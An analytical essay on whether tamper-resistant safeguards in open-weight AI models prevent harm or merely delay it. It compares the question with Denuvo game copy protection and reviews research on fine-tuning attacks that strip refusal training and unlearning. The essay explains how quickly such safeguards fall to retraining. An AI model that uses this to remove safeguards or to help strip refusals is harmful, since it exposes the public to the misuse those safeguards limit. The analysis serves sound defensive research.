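# Whether Delaying the Removal of Safeguards from Open-Weight AI Models Prevents Harm or Only Postpones It

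## What delay-only protection is and how to calculate its value

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and alter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all published such models. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, and people who want the harmful answers then retrain it until it stops refusing. Several research groups are trying to make that retraining slower and more expensive, though few hope to make it impossible. They can hope to gain some weeks or months in which the model is public but wrongdoers can't yet use it for whatever the safeguard covers.

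Delay-only protection is a safeguard that its makers expect somebody to break eventually, so its whole value lies in the period before that happens. Copy protection for PC games already provides this kind of value. William Volckmann's study of the Denuvo system, as TechSpot reported it, found that piracy costs a game around 20% of its revenue if pirates crack the protection soon after launch, and essentially nothing if the protection holds for twelve weeks. A safeguard in an AI model might prevent harm in a similar way, or it might only postpone it.

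### Why the safeguard has to sit inside the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can scan what users type and what the model returns, close the accounts of people who abuse it, and patch or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Publishing the weights removes nearly all of these protections. A filter released with the weights is a separate program on the user's own machine, and the user can choose not to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes such external tools as valuable to release but trivial to disable.

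That leaves built-in safeguards, which are properties of the weights themselves. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, train the finished model to refuse certain requests, or use "unlearning" methods to suppress knowledge the model has already picked up. It can also train the model in ways meant to make later retraining ineffective. A model's tamper resistance is how much time, money or retraining it takes someone with the weights to remove a safeguard.

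Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) on enough data, so a practical defence can only aim to make doing so onerous. It isn't clear that current defences achieve even that. A model may resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but those steps may take minutes to run and cost tens of dollars.

A developer can't take back an open-weight release, either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI can't roll back in this way. Hosting sites can delete their copies, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues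 (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, think that this is a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, though motivated ones will find a copy that someone has stored or re-hosted.

Copying also means that the relevant delay lasts only until the first competent person who is willing to share has removed the safeguard, so how long the average wrongdoer would have needed hardly matters. Suppose that removal takes an expert team three months. The team can then publish an uncensored model, which is a copy of the open-weight model without the trained habit of refusing harmful requests, and anyone can download it as easily as the original. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort possible wrongdoers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They argue that the interaction between these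 tiers matters more than any tier alone, since the people at the top can remove a model's safeguards and re-release it for the people at the bottom.

Two things limit how many people use a stripped copy. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run at all, so fewer people can use a stripped copy of one. And some people never look for a stripped copy. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds an economic model of release decisions in which default safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse even though sophisticated users can strip them at once. The 62% is an illustrative input, not a measurement, but the effect is surely real to some degree. Delay-only accounting sets it to zero and treats the safeguard as worthless from the day a stripped copy appears, so it will understate what the safeguard does against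 misuse by careless or casual people.

### The harm rate

The value of a delay depends on when the harm would have happened. Let the harm rate, written $h(t)$, be the expected harm per month at time $t$, counted in months from the model's release. Harm can be measured in money stolen, people injured or anything else that can be added up. For a rare disaster, the expected harm is the chance of the event multiplied by its size. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines a closely related quantity, the hazard rate, as the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11%. If that catastrophe would hurt 1,000 people, the harm rate at the start is 10 people a month.

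With no safeguard, the harm over the model's whole life is the area under the curve:

$$H = \int_0^\infty h(t)\,dt$$

Suppose a safeguard holds for $D$ months and then fails completely. Its value depends on how the harm rate changes afterwards, and there are two simple cases.

In one of them, harm follows the calendar. The harm in the tenth month after release is whatever it would have been anyway, regardless of whether the safeguard held through the first three. The delay then deletes the start of the curve and leaves the rest alone, and the harm avoided is the sum of $h(t)$ from 0 to $D$:

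$$A = \int_0^D h(t)\,dt$$

The share avoided is $A/H$. For example, a forged recording of a candidate might be meant for the last week of an election campaign. If the tool needed to make it is still locked that week, unlocking the tool a month later is too late for the recording to affect the election.

The alternative is that harm starts only when the safeguard is removed. The harm rate at time $t$ becomes $h(t-D)$, the same curve starting $D$ months late. For example, a fraud ring that needs an uncensored model will start later, but it will take as long to learn the tool, grow at the same pace and operate for as long as it would have without the delay. The area under the curve is unchanged, so the delay prevents no harm unless something in the world has changed in the meantime.

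Gan draws a parallel distinction, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, between two sources of danger in AI development. State hazard builds up with each month that a model of a given capability is in use. Step hazard comes from building a stronger model, and is the same whether a lab builds it slowly or quickly. Harm that accumulates over time resembles state hazard, because avoiding a month of exposure avoids that month's damage. Harm that begins only once the safeguard is removed resembles step hazard, because it follows the removal whether that happens early or late.

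Most real harm is presumably a mixture of the two kinds. If half of it follows the calendar and half waits until the safeguard is removed, the delay avoids half of what the calendar formula gives. Wrongdoers may also make up for lost time with a burst of activity once the stripped copy arrives, in which case the true figure again lies between zero and the formula's result. The calendar formula is best read as an upper limit on the harm a delay can avoid by itself.

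### A three-month delay, worked through

Suppose the safeguard holds for $D = 3$ months. The numbers below are hypothetical, and the curves are simple so that the sums are easy to check.

| Harm rate over time | Calculation | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every month | $1 - 2^{-3}$ | 87.5% |
| Halves every 24 months | $1 - 2^{-3/24}$ | 8.3% |
| Constant for 60 months, then zero | $3/60$ | 5% |
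| Rises steadily from zero over 60 months, then stops | $(3/60)^2$ | 0.25% |
| Any shape, but the curve starts only when the safeguard falls | same area, later | 0% |

The safeguard in every row costs the same to build, lasts three months and fails in the same way, but its value ranges from nearly total to zero.

The top row is the front-loaded case, where harm concentrates in the first weeks or months after release. Half of all the harm would have come in the first month, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third. Each added month of delay therefore avoids less harm than the one before. A one-month delay avoids 50% of the harm, while extending a delay from three months to six avoids only about 11 percentage points more.

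When harm rises steadily instead, a short delay avoids little of it, because the harm rate is still near zero in the first three months. Doubling the delay from three months to six quadruples the share avoided, but only to 1%. A one-year delay avoids 4%, and avoiding a quarter takes two and a half years. This pattern would fit misuse that grows slowly because people have to find the model, write guides for it and build services on top of it. For that kind of harm, a few weeks more or less of tamper resistance makes little difference, and only a very durable safeguard is worth much.

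The 60 months are also an assumption. If constant harm lasted 24 months instead, the share would be 12.5%. Someone who thinks people abandon models quickly will therefore value a delay more than someone who thinks people use old models for years, even if they agree on how long the safeguard lasts.

### How postponed harm can still shrink

The 0% in the bottom row is correct only if nothing else changes while the safeguard holds. That is a strong assumption, because harm that is only postponed can still become smaller during the delay.

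The least important reason is discounting, which counts a future cost for less than the same cost today. At a conventional rate of 3% a year, delaying harm by three months reduces its present value by $1 - 1.03^{-1/4}$, or about 0.7%, and halving that value would take a delay of about 23 years. Commey's model uses a rate of 0.35 a year, at which a three-month delay reduces the present value by 8.4%, but Commey presents that rate as an illustration, not an estimate. People also dispute whether injuries and deaths should be discounted merely because they happen later. Either way, discounting alone doesn't justify building a tamper-resistant model.

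Defences have a far larger effect on the value of a delay. Suppose harm would run at a constant rate for 60 months after the safeguard is removed, but 12 months after release defenders finish a countermeasure that halves the rate. With no safeguard, there are 12 months of full harm and 48 months of half harm, or 36 units if one unit is a month of harm at the full rate. A three-month delay shifts the harm to months 3 to 63, with 9 months at the full rate and 51 at half. The total is then 34.5 units, so the delay avoids 4.2% of the harm. If the countermeasure stopped the harm altogether, the delay would cut the total from 12 units to 9 and avoid 25%. In general, the delay moves three months of harm from before the countermeasure to after it, so it avoids three months' worth of whatever harm the countermeasure prevents.

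The weak point in this example is its assumption that the defenders' twelve months start when the model is released. If they start only when the first victims appear, because nobody funds a countermeasure to a threat that hasn't appeared yet, the countermeasure also arrives three months later and the delay prevents no harm. Whether a delay prevents harm can therefore depend on when the defenders start work.

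The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term adaptation buffer for the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, during which people can build defences. A delay-only safeguard lengthens the buffer, but people still have to use the extra time to build those defences. Gan similarly argues that pausing AI development is valuable only if research turns the extra time into protection. In Gan's numerical scenario, a lab that puts all its computing power into safety research needs 2.9 months to halve the danger from its models, so a three-month pause would let such a lab halve the danger about once.

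Commey gives the condition a formula. It concerns a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does, and it yields the chance that a representative defender finishes deploying protection before the period ends and before capable adversaries get an equivalent model from somewhere else:

$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu+\lambda)D}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which defenders finish, $\lambda$ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and $D$ is the length of the period, all in years. The same calculation applies to a safeguard that holds for $D$, provided that defenders can do their work while it holds. At Commey's baseline rates, defenders need 4.8 months on average and adversaries a little over a year, so a three-month period gives defenders about a 42% chance of finishing in time. In a much worse case that Commey also calculates, defenders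 need two years on average and adversaries three months. A one-year head start then succeeds only about 11% of the time, and so does an unlimited one. These rates are also assumptions, but they show why the length of a delay alone is a poor guide to its value.

Tse and colleagues reach a compatible view through risk management. They argue that how much risk a society can absorb depends on its resilience, meaning its capacity to withstand and recover from harm done with AI, so the same model could be too dangerous to release in one year and tolerable in another. A delay helps if resilience improves faster than the capabilities of freely available models, and they leave open whether it will.

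The last way postponed harm can shrink is through replacement, when another freely available model arrives that is as useful to wrongdoers. If this happens a month after the safeguard fails, wrongdoers depend on the model that had the safeguard for only that month, and most of the postponed harm can no longer be attributed to it. This doesn't help the victims, however, and arguments about delay tend to go wrong on this point.

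### Marginal harm and total harm

Total harm is all harm of a given kind, whichever model people use to cause it. Marginal harm is the harm that would not have happened if the developer had not released this particular model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal harm compared with existing technology, and this approach is now close to standard. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study of its own open-weight release, OpenAI gave more weight than before to the comparison with existing models, on the grounds that it could do nothing meaningful after release.

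Suppose again that harm occurs at a constant rate over 60 fixed calendar months. An equally capable rival with no effective safeguard comes out four months after the first model. If the first developer had released nothing, wrongdoers would have had to wait for the rival, so the marginal harm of its release is four months of harm. A safeguard that holds for three months avoids three months of harm, which is 75% of the marginal harm and 5% of the total.

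Both figures are correct, and they describe the same three months. The developer can truthfully say that its safeguard prevented three quarters of the damage its release could have done, and an official who has to deal with the victims can truthfully say that it made almost no difference. They could argue about the safeguard while agreeing on all the facts. Kapoor and colleagues found something similar in the wider debate about open models, where earlier work had looked at different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

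Replacement also limits how much harm a longer delay can prevent. If the safeguard held for six months instead of three, it would prevent all of the marginal harm but only 6.7% of the total, because wrongdoers would be using the rival from the fourth month on. Making the safeguard last beyond that date would prevent no more harm unless the rival's developer protected its model too.

The value of a delay also depends on when the rival arrives, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose the rival is equally likely to arrive in any month if it hasn't come yet, with the same average wait of four months. Sometimes it will arrive within a few weeks, while the safeguard is still holding, and the rest of the delay will prevent no harm. On average, the three-month delay then avoids about 53% of the marginal harm, down from 75% with a fixed four-month wait, and 3.5% of the total harm.

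What counts as a rival depends on the task. Commey notes that one model can substitute for another at finding software vulnerabilities but not at carrying out an intrusion without human help. Similar scores on a general benchmark therefore don't show that one model has replaced another for a particular kind of wrongdoer.

Marginal harm is a reasonable measure for a developer's own release decision, since a developer can only control its own releases, but it is a seriously flawed measure of whether the world has become safer. Suppose fifteen developers release equally capable, unprotected models, one every four months, and harm runs at a constant rate for all 60 months. The first release brings the harm forward by four months, so its marginal harm is four months' worth. The other fourteen add none, because wrongdoers already had an equivalent model. The marginal harm of all fifteen releases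 therefore totals four months' worth, and the remaining 56 months of harm are not attributed to any developer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues similarly warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in overall risk. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, because each release in a series can look acceptable on its own.

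So a claim that a delay "works" is incomplete unless it specifies whether it refers to marginal or total harm. The share of marginal harm prevented helps a developer decide whether protecting one release is worth the trouble. The share of total harm prevented matters to everyone else, and it will usually be much smaller.

### Three questions for any case

The value of a delay in a particular case depends on facts that the formula can't supply. It depends on how the harm is spread over time, whether blocked wrongdoers would give up or merely wait, and how long the protection holds, counted to the day the first usable copy without the safeguards circulates. It also depends on what changes before that day, such as whether defenders build something they would otherwise have built too late, or whether a rival model arrives that makes the safeguard irrelevant.

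## Denuvo: game sales concentrated in the weeks after launch

Denuvo is software that publishers build into PC games to stop people from running copies they haven't paid for. An Austrian company of the same name makes it and belongs to Irdeto, a larger anti-piracy business. Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* dates the software's first use to 2014, in the football game *FIFA 15*, and says some small studios have since bought it, though it was probably a heavy expense for them. Most of the known customers are large. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* mentions Electronic Arts, Ubisoft, Capcom and Sony.

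These companies have had good reason to expect the protection to fail. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, crackers (people who remove copy protection) took about a month to break the first version, which was already unusually long. The 2016 version held for about a year and a half, but in 2017 crackers were again releasing free copies on launch day. A new version in 2018 took them weeks or months of work per game until they broke it too in 2019. Between 2020 and 2025, only two people seem to have been cracking Denuvo, one after the other, and most protected games stayed uncracked. A publisher who paid for Denuvo could therefore get anywhere from a few hours to several years of protection, and couldn't know in advance how long it would last.

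Publishers paid anyway because a heavily marketed game makes most of its money around its release date. Many also act as though they were buying protection only for the launch period. Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix have released games with Denuvo and removed it months later, according to TechSpot. Some reports of Denuvo's contracts mention monthly fees or a charge per activation, which a publisher stops paying once it removes the software. Not all publishers remove it, though. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *Хакери вперше "зламали" всі ігри з сумнозвісним Denuvo, але є нюанс* (2026) lists the American football game *Madden NFL 24* among the last Denuvo games that pirates cracked, in April 2026. They had also cracked its successor by then.

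### Volckmann's estimates

In a paper published in *Entertainment Computing*, William Volckmann, an economist and mathematician at the University of North Carolina's Institute for Private Capital, tried to measure what the launch period is worth. The study covers 86 Denuvo games released between September 2014 and December 2022 on Steam, the largest PC game store.

Volckmann compared Denuvo games with one another, because publishers presumably buy protection for the games they expect people to pirate, which would make a comparison with unprotected games misleading. Crackers broke some Denuvo games within days, took months to break others, and never broke the rest. If the timing has nothing to do with the game itself, games cracked early and games cracked late would otherwise have sold in much the same pattern, so a gap that opens between them after a crack is the effect of piracy. TweakTown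 quotes Volckmann describing the method as exploiting the randomness of the cracks to estimate how much revenue Denuvo protects.

Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so Volckmann needed substitutes. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* reports that Volckmann used the number of new Steam reviews a game received and, for single-player games only, its average number of players.

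WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives the estimated loss for three crack dates. The last column converts each loss into the share of the possible loss that the delay avoided, the same ratio the harm-rate formula produces.

| When pirates crack the game | Loss of total revenue | Share of the possible loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Release week | about 20% | none |
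| Six weeks after release | about 5% | about 75% |
| Twelve weeks after release | near zero | nearly all |

A loss that halves with every three weeks the crack is delayed fits these figures well, falling from 20% at launch to 5% after six weeks and 1.25% after twelve. This curve is an interpolation, so the weekly values it gives are rough estimates. For a game that would earn $100 million if nobody ever cracked it, delaying the crack through the first week saves about $4.1 million, while delaying it through the tenth week saves about $0.5 million. Because the savings are concentrated in the early weeks, protection that fails after three months can still do almost everything its buyer wanted.

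Volckmann also reports that Denuvo protected a mean of 15% of total revenue and a median of 20%. These figures depend on when crackers actually broke each game in the sample. Denuvo saved the full 20% for games that went uncracked for at least twelve weeks, about 15% for games cracked after six weeks, and nothing for games cracked in their release week. The median of 20% suggests that at least half of the games went uncracked for twelve weeks, and the games cracked earlier pull the mean down to 15%. For example, if Denuvo saved 20% for three quarters of the games and nothing for the rest, the mean would be 15% and the median 20%.

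Some press accounts misreport these figures. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* gives the 15% and 20% as revenue that cracked games lose in their first twelve weeks, which would mean that piracy cost the typical cracked game 15%. The abstract, as quoted by Mui in *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds*, refers to total revenue and to sales that Denuvo protects, meaning that Denuvo saved the average game 15%.

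The mean is the useful figure for a publisher deciding whether to buy Denuvo, because the publisher doesn't know before launch whether its game will be cracked in a day or in a year. It can expect the average result if crackers keep working at the pace they did between 2014 and 2022.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

The substitutes for sales data are reasonable but imperfect. Counting reviews works if the number of reviews per copy sold stays the same when a crack appears, but Denuvo may itself affect how people review games. *PC-Spiele werden wegen Denuvo-Einsatz abgewertet*, a notice from the Rotterdam School of Management, mentions a study from the school suggesting that players rate games with Denuvo worse than games without it. If annoyed customers write more reviews while the protection is working and fewer once pirates have defeated it, reviews could drop even if sales did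 not, and the estimated loss would be too high.

Reviews could also make sales look more concentrated at launch than they are, because keen fans buy first and are probably more likely to review a game. But games get cheaper with age, so counting copies makes revenue look less concentrated than it is. It's hard to say which of these opposing errors is larger. Player counts help as a second measure, since a person can play a game without reviewing it.

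The assumption that crack dates are random matters more, since the whole method depends on it. Volckmann looked for traits that would predict a fast crack, including price and user ratings, and found none. TechSpot reports the same for genre, popularity and gameplay. But with a sample of only 86 games, a modest pattern could easily have gone unnoticed. TechSpot also notes that the timing looked random as long as cracking groups were interested in the game. A game that no group wants to crack is probably one that few people want to pirate. If the uncracked group includes such games, the two groups probably differ in demand for pirated copies as well as in luck.

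The crack date also depended heavily on a game's release year, because crackers were breaking games on launch day in 2017 and hardly breaking any in 2021. If games in 2021 kept selling for longer than games in 2017 for some unrelated reason, a simple comparison would make the difference look like an effect of Denuvo. Comparing only games from the same period removes this problem but leaves fewer games on each side.

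All 86 games had Denuvo, so Volckmann measured the 20% loss relative to an uncracked game with Denuvo, not the same game without it. If some customers refuse to buy games with Denuvo, every game in the sample lost them, and the comparison can't detect that loss. Mui extends the 20% to games that launch without protection. This is plausible, because free copies of an unprotected game are available from the first day, as they are for a game cracked at launch. But an unprotected game would also keep the customers whom Denuvo puts off, so its loss should be somewhat smaller.

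Denuvo has real drawbacks for paying customers. Tom's Hardware lists limits on how many machines a buyer can use, regular contact with Denuvo's servers, and the risk that a single-player game stops working if those servers close. It also reports stuttering and lower frame rates, which Denuvo denies causing. A cracking group called RUNE removed Denuvo and a second protection layer, VMProtect, from *Assassin's Creed Mirage*. In a recent test, the cracked game ran 15% faster on average than the version sold to customers, and its slowest moments were 76% faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands*. The test covered one game on one fast computer and couldn't separate the effects of the two layers.

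A publisher's net gain from Denuvo is therefore the 15% of revenue it protects on average, minus fees, developers' time, and sales lost to customers who avoid the game because of it. Nobody seems to have measured those lost sales well, but for a large game, Denuvo would have to drive away many customers before the publisher lost money by using it. After twelve weeks it protects almost no revenue, which is why Volckmann sees little justification for keeping it longer.

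### What happened in 2026

In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated a new way to defeat Denuvo that left the protection in the game but made it ineffective. Pirates call this a bypass, as distinct from a full crack, which removes the protection. Crackers had previously needed weeks or months for each title. Bypasses were much quicker to produce, and within a few months *Resident Evil Requiem* was circulating an hour after its release. Pirates had *Crimson Desert* and *Life is Strange: Reunion* on the day they came out.

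UNIAN reported that by late April pirates had broken every Denuvo game by one method or the other. Maruccia reached the same conclusion, except for a few virtual-reality games. FitGirl, who repackages pirated games into smaller downloads for a very large audience, called the protection "fully useless".

The protection still had some effect, because the bypasses were unpleasant to use. Players had to switch off major Windows security features, and TorrentFreak reported serious performance and stability problems on computers with Intel processors. FitGirl at first refused to distribute the bypasses and agreed only after their developers had reduced the risk. A full crack has none of these drawbacks. Tom's Hardware wrote that no full crack of a recent Denuvo version existed when the bypasses first spread. An anonymous cracker called voices38 then removed the protection from several recent games,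 including *Requiem*, according to Maruccia.

*Requiem* therefore lost its protection twice, within hours for anyone willing to lower their computer's defences and some weeks later for everyone else. Volckmann's figures come from a period when pirates mostly waited for full cracks, so they can't be applied directly to this case, but they do give a range. For a game with a bypass on its first day and a full crack after six weeks, the publisher should lose about 5% of revenue if nobody is willing to use the bypass, and about 20% if everyone who would have used a full crack uses the bypass instead. The real figure depends on how many would-be pirates care about the security of their own computers, and FitGirl's change of mind suggests that fewer did as the bypasses improved.

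Irdeto's head of communications, Daniel Butschek, told TorrentFreak in March that the company was preparing updated versions for the affected games and that they wouldn't run any slower. On 14 September Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California over 26 games. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them, so it relied on an American law that forbids people to break digital locks. Van der Sar believes this is the first time Denuvo has sued a cracker in the United States. The company wants damages and an order that would also cover future games and make it easier to have download links removed.

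The lawsuit reportedly led DenuvOwO, a group that had released bypasses for more than 60 games, to disband within two weeks. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, reports a forum user's opinion that others could take over without much difficulty because the group's releases seem to contain the source code.

Denuvo has had less success identifying voices38, who has kept publishing cracks during the search. The court let Denuvo demand account records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, the company that runs Steam. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Discord had only a deleted account, Reddit refused to hand anything over, and Valve produced seven accounts with differing billing names. In late November Denuvo asked for 90 more days, which would extend the search to 15 March 2027, according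 to ITHome's *Denuvo 追查破解者 voices38 身份未果* (2026).

One of them was for *Phantom Blade Zero*, an action game that was cracked less than a month after its release. eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero's Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked* doesn't mention an earlier bypass. If there wasn't one, Denuvo was again delaying pirates by a few weeks, at least for that game. On the interpolated curve, a crack after three or four weeks costs a publisher about 8% to 10% of revenue, so the protection would have saved roughly half the revenue the publisher could have lost to piracy.

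Nobody knows how much the failures of 2026 cost publishers. *Phantom Blade Zero* had sold more than 4 million copies by early November, but that figure includes consoles, and nobody can observe what the game would have sold on PC without the crack. In October, the Entertainment Software Association, the games industry's trade body, asked the US government to put voices38 on its official list of major piracy threats and estimated losses from piracy of more than €1 billion between March and August. According to TecnoAndroid's *Denuvo, l'ESA vuole il cracker voices38 nella lista nera USA*, the association counted 15.4 million people on file-sharing networks and assumed that each would otherwise have spent about €65. The estimate is an upper limit at best, because many people who download a free game would never have paid for it. Volckmann tried to isolate the part of piracy that does replace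 sales.

Publishers' decisions about whether to keep using Denuvo are indirect evidence of its value. UNIAN reported in the spring that more publishers were giving it up, citing the removal of a mention of Denuvo from the Steam page of *Star Wars: Galactic Racer*. But eTeknix later listed that game among crackers' recent targets, and *Phantom Blade Zero* also shipped with Denuvo after months of launch-day bypasses. Some publishers evidently still think it's worth the money. This is weak evidence, because they may be wrong or may have signed contracts before the bypasses appeared.

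### Why a delay is worth money here

The main reason is that demand for a game fades with or without piracy. Advertising and reviews cluster around the release, players want to join in while their friends are talking about the game, and within a few months something newer has replaced it. This decline starts at release, even if the game is cracked much later. By the time *Madden NFL 24* was cracked, its most valuable weeks were long over. Losses to piracy therefore depend on how soon after release a crack appears, and delaying it permanently prevents part of them.

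The loss is also money, which makes partial or unreliable protection much easier to accept. A publisher can compare the expected savings with the fees. It can also average over its catalogue, so that savings on other games make up for one that is cracked on launch day. In the example of the $100 million game, protection that lasts six weeks leaves a loss of $5 million, which everyone involved can accept. An average is much less comforting when the loss is an injury or a death, because keeping some people safe doesn't compensate those who were hurt.

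The publisher decides whether to use Denuvo and gets most of the benefit. It pays for the software, keeps the revenue that Denuvo protects, and can remove Denuvo when it stops being useful. Denuvo also burdens customers by slowing their games, but they can refuse to buy, which gives the publisher a reason to care. By contrast, an AI developer that spends money on tamper resistance mostly protects people who will never pay it anything.

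The publisher also controls the supply of the game it protects. No rival can release its own unprotected *Resident Evil Requiem* a month later, and someone who wants to play that game won't be satisfied with a cracked copy of another. Substitutes are therefore hardly a concern, and all that matters is when somebody cracks this particular game.

Finally, a delay protects revenue only if enough people buy the game rather than wait for the crack. Volckmann's results are fairly direct evidence that they do, because the estimated loss from a crack falls by three quarters between week one and week six. If every would-be pirate waited, the loss would be the same in both weeks, since the same people would end up with free copies. Some people surely do wait, but most of them would never have bought the game at full price, so they cost the publisher little.

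This impatience may depend on not knowing when the crack will come. For most of the years Volckmann studied, a player who held out for a crack might have waited three weeks or forever, and buying the game was the only way to be sure of playing soon. If a cracker reliably broke every big release within a month, players would know roughly how long they had to wait, and more of them would presumably do so. The 2014 to 2022 estimates would then overstate the value of a month of protection, even if Denuvo held for exactly as long as it used to.

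## Tamper-resistant language models: how long current safeguards hold

Nobody seems to keep a public record of when AI safeguards are broken, like the ones that show when games were cracked, so researchers measure durability in the laboratory. They retrain a safeguarded model on material related to the ability its developer tried to block, test it at intervals, and count the training steps until the ability returns. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text.

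Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define this count formally. In slightly simplified notation, the recovery time is

$$\tau = \min_{A}\ \min\{\,t : L_A(t) \le \epsilon\,\}$$

where $L_A(t)$ is the model's error on the blocked task after $t$ steps of attack $A$, and $\epsilon$ is the error at which the researchers count the ability as restored. The first minimum runs over all the attacks they consider, because a wrongdoer is free to choose the fastest. Every attack that succeeds in a test therefore sets an upper limit on the recovery time, and further testing can only lower that limit.

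### Why a number of steps isn't a delay

Training steps differ in size between studies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, retrained their models on about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, used about 262,000, so one of their steps covered as many tokens as eight or nine of the steps in *Deep Ignorance*. Other researchers count training examples instead. For instance, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, write that fewer than 100 examples can reverse some unlearning methods.

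The computing cost of removing a safeguard is the number of training steps multiplied by the chip time per step and the rental price of the chip. The computing time is the total chip-hours divided by the number of chips. Renting ten times as many chips costs about the same and finishes the job up to ten times sooner, so a high price doesn't by itself mean a long delay. The wrongdoer's own hours must be added, and they may be the larger part, since somebody has to collect the material, set up the training and check the result. Some ways around a safeguard don't involve retraining, so even an accurate measure of resistance to retraining may overstate the protection.

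### Llama 2 and TAR

Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 with fairly robust refusal training. Mazeika (2024), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, said in his talk *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of retraining could remove the safeguards, and that he thought somebody had done so within a week of the release. He was recalling this rather than reporting a measurement, but it is one of the few calendar figures available. A few steps take minutes at most, so nearly all of that week must have passed before anyone tried it.

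Under the formula for harm that depends on the calendar date, a one-week delay avoids about 15% of total harm if the harm halves every month, and about 0.4% if it continues at a constant rate for 60 months.

Mazeika's talk presented a method meant to do better, TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with an ordinary safeguard. They then simulate an attacker who retrains the model, measure how far the attacker got, and adjust the original weights so that the next simulated attacker gets less far. The training minimises a sum of two terms:

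$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights. The first term, averaged over the simulated attacks, is small when the model still fails at the dangerous task after an attack. The second is small when the model has kept its general abilities. The two $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts.

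With one version of $L_{\text{TR}}$, the model learned to obstruct only the attacker's first few steps, and the attacker then recovered quickly. Another version taught it to obstruct the simulated attack along its whole length. Tamirisa and colleagues used the second version and reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps in tests with up to 26 attacks. They had added some of these attacks after finding that earlier versions of the method failed against them. Mazeika said that the tests used models of about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and that the method reduced the models' general ability somewhat.

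The headline comparison averages the results over 26 attacks. That is sensible for ranking methods, but the delay depends on the worst result, because a wrongdoer needs only one attack to work. Tamirisa and colleagues also assumed an attacker with limited computing power, enough for 500 steps, for example. They set aside anyone willing to use a significant fraction of the computing it took to train the model, since such an attacker could train a new one. This leaves out many attackers who could run far more than 500 steps but have far too little computing power to train a new model.

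Qi and colleagues later re-evaluated TAR. O'Brien and colleagues summarise that work and a study by Che and colleagues as finding that TAR struggled to resist retraining and damaged the models' fluency and unrelated abilities. O'Brien's team left TAR out of their own comparisons for these reasons, and because it was expensive and delicate to run.

TAR's trouble under outside testing is typical. Casper and colleagues find that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best defences withstand only several hundred steps when other teams test them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure but takes it from earlier research, so it isn't independent confirmation. Researchers used *TamperBench* (2026), a common toolkit for such tests, to run nine attacks on 21 open-weight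 models, some of which had extra defences. The defences that developers had added after the main training largely failed.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

The methods so far try to suppress what a model has already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning it at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about dangerous biology removed. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a small classifier then reviewed them. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. The two-stage filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training took, and the researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

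*Deep Ignorance* used harmless multiple-choice questions as a proxy for the dangerous expertise that filtering the training data was meant to block. Models trained on the filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. They also did not regain the blocked knowledge after retraining on unrelated text, which matters because businesses routinely adapt open-weight models to their own documents.

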